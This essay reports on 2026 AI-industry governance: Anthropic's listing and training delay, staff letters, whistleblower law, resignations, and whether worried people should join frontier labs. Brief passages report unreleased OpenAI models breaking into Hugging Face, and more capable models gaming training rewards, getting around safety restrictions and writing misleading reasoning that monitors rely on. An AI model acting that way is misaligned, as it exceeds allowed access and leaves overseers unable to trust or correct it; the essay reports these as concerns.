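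In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on pretraining that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. Amodei's essay may have made it easier for a rival to propose this publicly, but Pachocki also had OpenAI data showing that pretraining was improving at a remarkable rate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such limits would help, though less than other measures.

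### What the stock market changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company had told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ordinary shareholders cannot replace the board, and the company's legal form gives directors some protection from lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit.

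Lease commitments can also put financial pressure on the founders. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so the leases equal about six years of revenue at that rate. The company can afford them only if it keeps growing quickly. It will owe the rent even if it stops training models, so a long pause in training would cost much more than it would have in 2023.

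In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that it had done so. This is some evidence that the founders' control of the votes works as they intended. But Anthropic delayed a model that no customer was using yet, and it had plenty of cash at the time. Holding back a finished model while a rival sold a better one would be a harder test.

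The listing also makes it easier for Anthropic employees who can sell their shares to object or leave, because they no longer need the job. Employees whose shares have not yet vested have more to lose, and they can now check what those shares are worth on any trading day. Both groups could one day vote on who fills the seventh seat on the board.

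## Letters, refusals and resignations by AI company staff

Anthropic's founders responded to their disagreements with OpenAI by starting another company, but few employees could do that. Employees who lose an argument inside an AI company can sign a public letter, speak out while keeping their job, talk to a journalist, refuse a task or resign. Staff at the leading companies tried most of these between 2024 and 2026. It is much harder to tell whether they changed anything than to describe what they did.

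### The 2024 letter

In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Weeks earlier, the company had begun releasing former staff from their promises not to criticise it.

The signatories wanted AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to encourage open discussion, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that companies have trade secrets to protect. But a document showing how a model got past its safety tests could reveal both a danger and a trade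 secret, and an employee and an employer would probably disagree about which mattered more.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report wrongdoing. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that these laws tend to protect people only if they report a subject the law covers, which in many laws means a violation of the law, and follow the official reporting procedure.

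An employee who reports a forged safety certificate would usually meet the first condition. But a company that releases a model without the tests its own policy requires may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. They also note that protection is generally weaker in the private sector, which develops most of these models.

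Three months later California adopted SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, which is part of what the 2024 signatories had asked for.

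SB 53 closes some of the gap. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips a test its framework requires may now be breaking the law. But each company writes its own framework, and an employee who thinks it is too weak has to show a specific and substantial danger. That is much harder for someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast than for someone who has watched a model give working instructions for a biological weapon. SB 53 also does not protect people who go to a newspaper, or researchers who train models and have no responsibility for assessing risk.

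### What 1,171 employees asked for

The next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was addressed to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By the next day it had 1,171, all from employees of frontier AI companies, and by September it had more than 1,300.

The signatories asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the tools would presumably include ways to check that rivals had slowed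 down too.

The statement did not call for a pause or ask the companies to do anything. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, so employees of those two companies took little risk by signing. The leaders' support probably made the statement harder for Washington to ignore, but it also makes the statement weak evidence that staff were pushing their employers. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist's signature became public, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. That is consistent with the statement, which assumes that nobody will slow down alone.

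John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters because people who are worried may not know how many of their colleagues are worried too. Suppose ten employees would each speak publicly once enough others had. The first needs nobody else to have spoken, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on, so eventually all ten speak. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first speaks alone and nobody follows, although the group is almost as worried as before. A letter published with 1,134 names on its first day avoids this problem.

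### Jacob Coxon leaves and Evan Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

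Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon left two months before then, as he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. If he had waited, his first shares would have vested shortly before the company's stock market listing. Giving them up is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. It does not show that he was right. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. He therefore had no violation to report, and SB 53 would have been of little use to him.

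Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Hubinger's reply is in some ways better evidence than the resignation. He runs the research meant to solve the problem, and he had no reason to exaggerate how far it was from succeeding. But he was risking less than a dissenter at another company might. Amodei soon made a similar argument in an essay, which Hubinger quoted approvingly. Hubinger's candour shows what an employee can say when the company's leaders mostly agree, but it doesn't reveal much about what happens when leaders disagree.

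Researchers who study resistance to authoritarian governments use the terms "breaking" and "binding" for roughly what Hirschman called exit and voice. Just Security's *When Loyalties Shift* argues that the two work well together, because people outside can attract attention while people inside organise colleagues and gather information. Coxon and Hubinger did something like this, apparently without planning it. Coxon's resignation gave Hubinger an occasion to speak, and his agreement made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a new employee who had misunderstood the company.

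However, Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) warns that a person who resigns may be replaced by someone more compliant. Anthropic can presumably find another researcher to train models, and that person may worry less than Coxon did.

### A hundred million views

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike was far more senior than Coxon and had made nearly the same complaint.

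Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, so many were ready to hear something bad about AI companies. Luck may also have contributed. People often find a claim more plausible after hearing it repeatedly, and a small early advantage in visibility can grow very large. This can happen to true and false claims alike, so the number of views is not evidence about the danger.

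Politicians reacted within about two days, but nothing they said or proposed obliged a company to do anything. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

### What the dates can show

Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI within days of Coxon's resignation. The order of events in 2026 allows a partial test of whether the resignation prompted the essay.

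| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* appears, with Amodei's signature |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger publicly agrees with him |
| Days later | Amodei publishes his first pacing essay |
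| 24 November | Axios reports that staff doubt their newest models can be released safely |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay to pretraining |

Coxon cannot have given Amodei the idea that the industry might need to slow down, because Amodei had signed the statement six weeks earlier. The link to the statement in Amodei's essay does not show that his staff had changed his mind, since he had signed it himself. The reasons he gave were faster AI progress and the break-in at Hugging Face, both of which came before the resignation.

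The resignation could still have affected when he published or how strongly he wrote. His own explanation does not rule this out, since few chief executives would want to credit a departing employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 20% chance that a resignation like Coxon's would influence the timing. If it would, the chance of an essay within days is 60%. If it would not, the chance is 20%. Once the essay appears, the observer should raise the estimate to

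*(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%*

But a lot was happening that month, and Amodei might well have published then anyway. If there was a 50% chance of an essay without Coxon's influence, the estimate rises only to about 23%. The timing is therefore weak evidence that Coxon had an effect. Private drafts or messages from before 8 September would be far more informative.

### Doubts about unreleased models

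In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

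They described two technical difficulties. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted, including by getting around safety restrictions. Developers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes leave it out or write a misleading version. A company may therefore have less reliable evidence about its most dangerous model than about an older one.

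Mills does not say how many employees hold these views, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a journalist. The sources are anonymous, so it is also hard to know how closely each one worked with the models. Still, they had information that outsiders lacked, and less reason than an executive preparing a share sale to make their employer look powerful or safe.

Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models supports this.

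The spokesperson also mentioned that Anthropic had delayed pretraining to improve security. Amodei announced the delay six days later, but the article probably did not cause it, because the company had apparently already decided on it. The same employees may have raised their worries internally much earlier. If so, they would have influenced the decision, but comparing published dates would not reveal this.

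### Whether refusing works better than speaking

Employees can also stay and refuse a particular task. There is little evidence about refusals at AI companies, but political scientists have studied something similar in countries undergoing democratic backsliding, where an elected government weakens democracy. Such a government needs the cooperation of "pillars of support" such as security forces, businesses and religious organisations.

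Pinckney and Trilling (2025), in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, collected data on four kinds of pillar and on resistance campaigns in a random sample of backsliding periods. Random selection keeps famous revolutions from dominating the results. Members of a pillar who stopped cooperating, for example by refusing orders or going on strike, succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 33% for verbal protest. When a campaign relied mainly on quiet outreach to a pillar, such as private meetings and building relationships, that pillar moved towards democracy 39% of the time.

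The 39% measures how often activists won over a group, while the 67% and 33% measure how often the group's own actions worked. The 39% therefore can't be compared with the other two figures, and it doesn't show that an employee who argues quietly with managers has a better chance than one who protests publicly.

The sample is also small. Pinckney and Trilling's data contain 293 actions by members of these pillars, and 57% were verbal or physical protests. That leaves about 126 actions of all other kinds combined, and several refusals during one crisis are not independent evidence. If the refusals amounted to only 12 independent cases, of which 8 succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

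Even with more data, refusing might not cause the difference, because people may refuse orders mainly when a government already looks weak. Suppose that weak governments back down 80% of the time and strong ones 20% of the time, whatever anyone does. If 80% of refusals happen under weak governments, refusals will appear to succeed 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If only 20% of verbal protests happen under weak governments, protests will appear to succeed 32% of the time. These are almost exactly the rates Pinckney and Trilling found, although neither tactic has any effect in this example.

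Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* reports their most striking result. Opponents of democratic backsliding had about a 7.5% chance of stopping it when they used only official channels such as elections and lawsuits, and a 51.7% chance when there was also a civil resistance movement. The same caution applies here, because large movements may form mostly in countries where they have a good chance of winning.

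These results probably don't apply to AI companies. An AI company can recruit from its rivals, while a government cannot easily hire a new army. If OpenAI's staff refused to train a model, Google's could still train a similar one. People resisting democratic backsliding mostly agree on what they want to restore, but worried AI researchers disagree about whether to fix the newest models, keep them internal or stop building them. The clearest case of mass pressure by AI staff was the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, which brought Sam Altman back as CEO.

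Refusals have occasionally worked at technology companies. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Google had postponed a security feature it needed to win sensitive military contracts after a group of its engineers refused to build it. Those engineers had skills that were hard to replace at short notice. Similarly, three employees could hold up a release by refusing to approve the result of a safety test that the company's framework requires, if nobody else can run the test. A company with 300 engineers writing training code could probably cover for three who refused to work.

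The law gives limited protection to staff who refuse work. California protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but a company could generally dismiss an employee for refusing a lawful task that they consider dangerous. Staff bargaining power may also be shrinking. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies may soon automate AI research. A company that needs fewer researchers has less to lose when they refuse.

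## The argument over taking a job at an AI company

Many people who worry about AI have to decide whether to join an AI company, as Jacob Coxon had to decide whether to leave one. Some of them turn to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) by 80,000 Hours, a career advice group with close ties to effective altruism. The group thinks some of them should join. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks none of them should, and that those who already have should quit.

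### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours's recommendation is "it's complicated", because the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. It thinks a job at a frontier AI company is the best available way for some people to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, while other jobs at the same companies may be extremely harmful.

It favours roles in technical safety research, some AI governance work, writing a company's rules for releasing models safely, and information security. In its view, the vast majority of other jobs, from building larger models to sales and recruitment, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its main effects is faster progress towards transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society drastically) while nobody knows how to build it safely. The rule has exceptions, such as for someone who has looked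 hard at a company's leaders and trusts them a great deal.

80,000 Hours also thinks that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, although influence can be a bonus. Its view seems to have shifted. The summary of the original version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (June 2023), listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as an advantage, and the current summary does not. Koehler (2024) explains in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that the group decided on a revision in May 2024 because the past year's events had made it more concerned about these companies. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and lost the fight that followed, and the leaders of the company's Superalignment team resigned that month.

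The revision came out in August 2024 and was still the last substantial one in September 2026, so parts of it are out of date. It warns that Meta's chief AI scientist is a prominent sceptic of AI safety, but by July 2026 Meta had a chief scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. That month, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the group would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI had become an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The group did not revise its advice on AI companies, so it is steering more experienced people towards AI with two-year-old advice about some of the largest employers.

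80,000 Hours' advice draws on three surveys of people it considers experts. The first asked whether people worried about AI should be open to jobs that make it more capable, and the other two were follow-ups. The surveys collected opinions, so they cannot show what happened to people who took such jobs. The group also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

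### Better access, and what to do with it

One argument for joining, made by 80,000 Hours, is that safety researchers may have access to stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators inside a frontier company than outside. LintzA predicted in *The Game Board has been Flipped* (January 2025) that companies would keep their best models to themselves for longer, which would leave outsiders with little to contribute.

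Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at the non-profit Redwood Research, replied that events of the previous year suggested the opposite. Models with downloadable weights had moved closer to the best ones, and he thought researchers inside the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. He still agreed that a lot of the best safety research happened inside the companies.

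LintzA's prediction looks better now than when it was made. By November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models that outsiders could not study without permission. But METR's staff at Anthropic have shown that people can get much of an employee's access without becoming employees or owning shares. There are only six of them, so this is not yet an alternative for most people.

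In the discussion of LintzA's post, Joe Rogero said he had come to favor having at least a few safety-conscious people in the major companies, so that the safety movement would have some idea of what was happening there. Elmore asked how an employee's knowledge would reach anyone else. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and she thought those who kept to them would learn a lot but tell nobody. California's SB 53 now protects employees who make certain reports to the state, but not a researcher who only wants the public to know how fast AI development is moving.

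### Safety work that speeds up AI

80,000 Hours believes that people in safety jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Its clearest example is security, because keeping thieves away from a dangerous model is useful whether or not the company was wise to build it. Good publicity, by contrast, isn't useful if the company is irresponsible.

Safety research is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of this kind of research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree strongly about which research does.

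One of the anonymous experts it quotes thinks that a single person's contribution to acceleration is negligible. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more would have increased the number by 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, that person would bring forward each year's progress by

*8,760 hours / 6,000 ≈ 1.5 hours*

The expert thought that the benefits of learning the field and shaping its norms were likely to be much larger.

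But the average conference author is a poor guide to how much an engineer at a frontier company speeds up AI. If 300 people determine how quickly a company's next model arrives, one more equally good person brings it forward by about 29 hours a year. The expert also assumed that speeding up AI early on would reduce safety only slightly, because the critical period was still some way off. That is much harder to believe in late 2026. 80,000 Hours is wary of the whole argument because people could use it to justify almost anything, but does not want to rule it out.

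Faster AI research might even reduce risk. If researchers slow down while chipmakers do not, unused computing power could build up and make later progress more sudden and more dangerous. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously but notes that Altman undermined OpenAI's version of it by pursuing large ventures to expand computing power. Other people join AI companies because they think a careful company should be in the lead, which is the bet Anthropic's founders made.

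### Who would do the job instead

80,000 Hours is not very convinced by the common argument that if someone turns down a job at an AI company, another person will do the same work. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that good candidates are scarce.

Scarcity matters because it affects what the runner-up for a job does next. Suppose a new engineer would do 100 units of work a year and the runner-up would do 90. If the runner-up would otherwise leave the industry, the engineer adds only 10 units by accepting. But if a rival company has a post it cannot fill, the runner-up goes there instead. The industry then gets 190 units rather than 90, so the engineer adds 100, the same as if nobody could have replaced them.

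In another version of the argument, the replacement is less careful rather than less able. After Elmore told worried employees to quit, a forum member called Jason asked her whether their replacements might make things worse. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, because these employees were not really helping. She added that the movement outside would become clearer and more effective. Another member, OscarD, wondered why companies would pay such high salaries to people who made no difference. Will Aldred suggested that these employees might do little for safety but still help to build a product that sells.

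If Aldred is right, a less able replacement could be an improvement. Remmelt Ellen accepts this, and writes in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join. They would build dangerous models more slowly, and the public might trust them less.

Preferring that a less talented person take the job makes sense for roles that build more powerful models, but much less sense for roles that guard the model weights or test for dangerous abilities, where a less talented replacement means weaker security or a missed warning. So people cannot decide whether to take a job based only on how replaceable they are.

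### Lending a company credibility

Elmore thinks the real harm is that people who work at AI companies, hope to, or have friends there become reluctant to criticise the companies. Some have signed confidentiality agreements, and others defer to their social circle. She thinks they would achieve more by speaking out and adding to the pressure for regulation. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she commented "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*.

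Career advisers can also lend credibility to AI companies. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless for groups like 80,000 Hours to advertise its jobs. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* describes a slower effect, in which career advice gave the most ethically motivated people, who might have put up with low academic salaries, "a green light to go for the companies". The commenter thinks this has weakened the role universities could have played as independent critics and government advisers.

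Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful, and he made three replies. First, in his experience, people who want jobs in AI policy have stronger reasons to watch what they say than people who deal with AI companies. Second, he argued that the danger of silence is a reason for some worried people, but not all, to keep their distance from the companies. Third, he said that company researchers can get more attention, and he doubted that a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had nearly as much effect if an unaffiliated group had written it.

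The underlying disagreement between Elmore and Cotton-Barratt is about what would make AI safer. Elmore wants the public to see training ever larger models as morally wrong until someone can show that it is safe, and each respected researcher who joins a company makes that harder. Cotton-Barratt thinks such a consensus is practically unattainable unless something else changes first, and that agreement among scientists could be one such change.

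The events of September 2026 give some support to each side. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic, so joining does not always silence people, at least where their leaders mostly agree with them. His position also made the statement more newsworthy, but Coxon attracted far more attention by quitting.

### Ten worried people in a careless company

Elmore thinks it absurd to expect one worried person to influence a company of a thousand that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. 80,000 Hours largely agrees about influence on the company as a whole, which is why it treats influence as a bonus. Shlegeris has a narrower idea of what insiders could do. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company in a great hurry whose leaders voice concern about AI acting against its makers' wishes without acting on it. Ten employees take that danger seriously.

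They have hardly any political capital. Shlegeris thinks all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. Their safety measures therefore have to be cheap and must not make colleagues' work harder. He pictures a company where employees can mostly act on their own initiative, and he thinks ten thoughtful people there could substantially reduce the risk. Researchers elsewhere could help by developing measures that the ten could adopt on a small budget.

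Rohin Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make someone's work harder, since even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. He added that information flows badly in a company of more than a thousand people unless somebody works to improve it. A defender of the argument answered that Google's systems are unusually complicated. Shah conceded that the ten could probably check records of how colleagues had used the company's models without getting in the way much.

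They also disagreed about how much computing power the group would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagined it having 3% of the company's total. A proportional share for ten people among about a thousand researchers would be 1%, but a commenter who had argued for the higher figure thought the group could get more because other teams would also find some of its projects useful. Shah estimated about 0.3%, arguing that safety work needs less computing power than building models, and that other researchers would already have been doing the group's projects if the company had found them valuable.

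OpenAI's apparently broken promise of computing power to its Superalignment team supports the lower figure. In 2023 it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had then. Once the company's total has grown about sevenfold, 3% of it is more than that promised share, and a careless company is unlikely to be more generous than OpenAI was. But Shah thought the group could do useful work with 0.3%, so the argument does not depend on this number.

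Other commenters on *Ten people on the inside* raised problems that more computing power would not solve. The company might keep its teams separate, so the ten never see the riskiest work. It might stop hiring people with these worries because it decides they cause trouble. Or it might use AI to do most of the research and leave the important decisions to a small trusted group. Shah also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, and a defender accepted that at least some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

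Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* later questioned whether developers choose safety measures by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. If they don't, the ten employees could propose an effective measure with few drawbacks and still have it rejected.

No public case properly tests the argument. OpenAI's researchers got GPT-6.1 Astra delayed in September 2026, but their leaders already had reasons to be cautious, so their situation differed from the one Shlegeris describes.

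Shlegeris's argument also leads to different advice about where to work. 80,000 Hours thinks it is much better to join a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them, but Shlegeris thinks one more person matters least there. He excludes Anthropic from the argument because many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place. He usually advises safety staff against leaving a company that has very few such staff. For someone with the right skills and a thick skin, a careless company may be the better choice, though it is probably also harder to keep one's judgement there.

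### The one-in-ten guess

Most arguments for joining assume that the person will still care about the same things several years later. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But it warns that people who think a company takes the dangers too lightly may come to worry less themselves, partly for social reasons. This is plausible, since debaters' beliefs shifted towards sides that organisers had randomly assigned them.

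Elmore is far more pessimistic. In a comment on LintzA's post on 30 January 2025, she predicted that "generously" one in ten safety-minded researchers who join an AI company would succeed. She expected the others to adopt the company's values before they could make a difference. She had once considered a similar plan for wild animals, getting sympathetic people into US wildlife and environmental agencies so they could influence decisions when the time came. After some interviews and a look at historical cases, she decided it was a bad idea.

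She gave no count of people who had stayed or drifted, at the agencies or at AI companies. OscarD compared them with members of the effective altruism movement who took highly paid jobs, for example in finance, to donate much of their salary. He guessed that significantly more than 10% of them had kept their values, but admitted he had no data either.

The comparison is weak, as OscarD partly recognised. A bank has no stake in whether its traders give to malaria charities, but an AI company's plans may directly conflict with what a worried employee wants. Donors can also check their own behaviour by looking at a bank statement, while a safety researcher who has gradually stopped objecting has no such record.

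Elmore's guess can stand in for the first factor in the rough formula for working from inside. With the same illustrative values as before for the chance of having a say (0.2) and the shift in the decision (0.05), the result changes as follows:

| Chance of still holding the aim and the post | Benefit per person | People needed to change one decision | Net effect if the work does 0.001 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
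| 0.5 | 0.005 | 200 | +0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | About 330 | +0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 |

If Elmore's figure is right, a job that would otherwise be worth taking does only as much good as harm. The nine in ten people who drift keep working, so all ten do the harm but only one provides the benefit.

However, her guess may not belong in the first column. She may have used "success" to mean someone who keeps the aim and gets to use it. In that case, 0.1 replaces the product of the first two factors, and the benefit is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This is more than the 0.003 in the middle row, so her guess would be the more optimistic one.

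Drift also matters less in some jobs. A security engineer who stops worrying about catastrophe will probably go on protecting the model's weights, because the company pays for that work, but someone who joined to argue for caution achieves nothing once they stop arguing. This is a good reason to choose a job whose ordinary work is useful, as 80,000 Hours recommends, and to expect little from influence.

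Ebenezer Dukakis replied to Elmore's comment that influence runs in both directions, so worried employees would affect their colleagues too. Elmore answered that a few researchers were up against some of the most valuable companies in the world. Jason later suggested that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. A new employee at a company of a thousand people hears 999 colleagues but is only one of the 999 voices each of them hears, whereas a chief scientist has much more influence.

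People who already work at these companies may have more influence than a newcomer can expect. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. It also names two people, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose influence came after they left.

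### Conditions for joining and for leaving

Elmore proposes no safeguards because she doesn't think anyone should take the job. Some supporters of joining have suggested safeguards. Jason has too, though he took no side on whether Elmore was right and was open to the possibility that no safeguard works.

Before starting, a new employee can publicly commit, as Jason suggests, to "yellow lines", which would make them seriously reconsider the job, and "red lines", which would make them leave. Other people can then notice if the employee's views change without a good reason. The commitment also answers part of Elmore's complaint, because a company cannot easily present someone as satisfied with its conduct if they have said publicly what they object to.

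The lines work best when somebody else could tell whether they have been crossed. "I'll leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is useless, because the employee's idea of what is irresponsible may drift. "I'll reconsider if the company drops its promise to pause" is much better. Anyone who wrote that down when they joined Anthropic in 2023 would have had to reconsider in February 2026. They might have found the company's reasons convincing and stayed, but they would have had to explain why to the people who had read their commitment.

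A change of role is also a reason to reassess the job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. It tells employees to act if their work no longer has the effect they joined for.

Friends outside the company can check whether your views are changing. 80,000 Hours warns against a life in which everyone you talk to depends on the company's success for their income. In the discussion of LintzA's post, Dukakis proposes asking friends to monitor you and to hold an intervention if necessary. Elmore would presumably reply that the friends' views will change too. It would help if at least one of these friends opposed your taking the job and has no wish to work in the industry.

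The last condition is financial independence. Jason recommends living well below an AI company salary and saving most of the rest. An employee who takes home $300,000 a year and spends $100,000 can save enough in one year to live for two without a job. Employees may be unable to sell their shares for years, and 80,000 Hours adds that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of hiring someone who still owns them. Selling shares as soon as the rules allow makes it easier to leave and to get a job checking the company's work afterwards.
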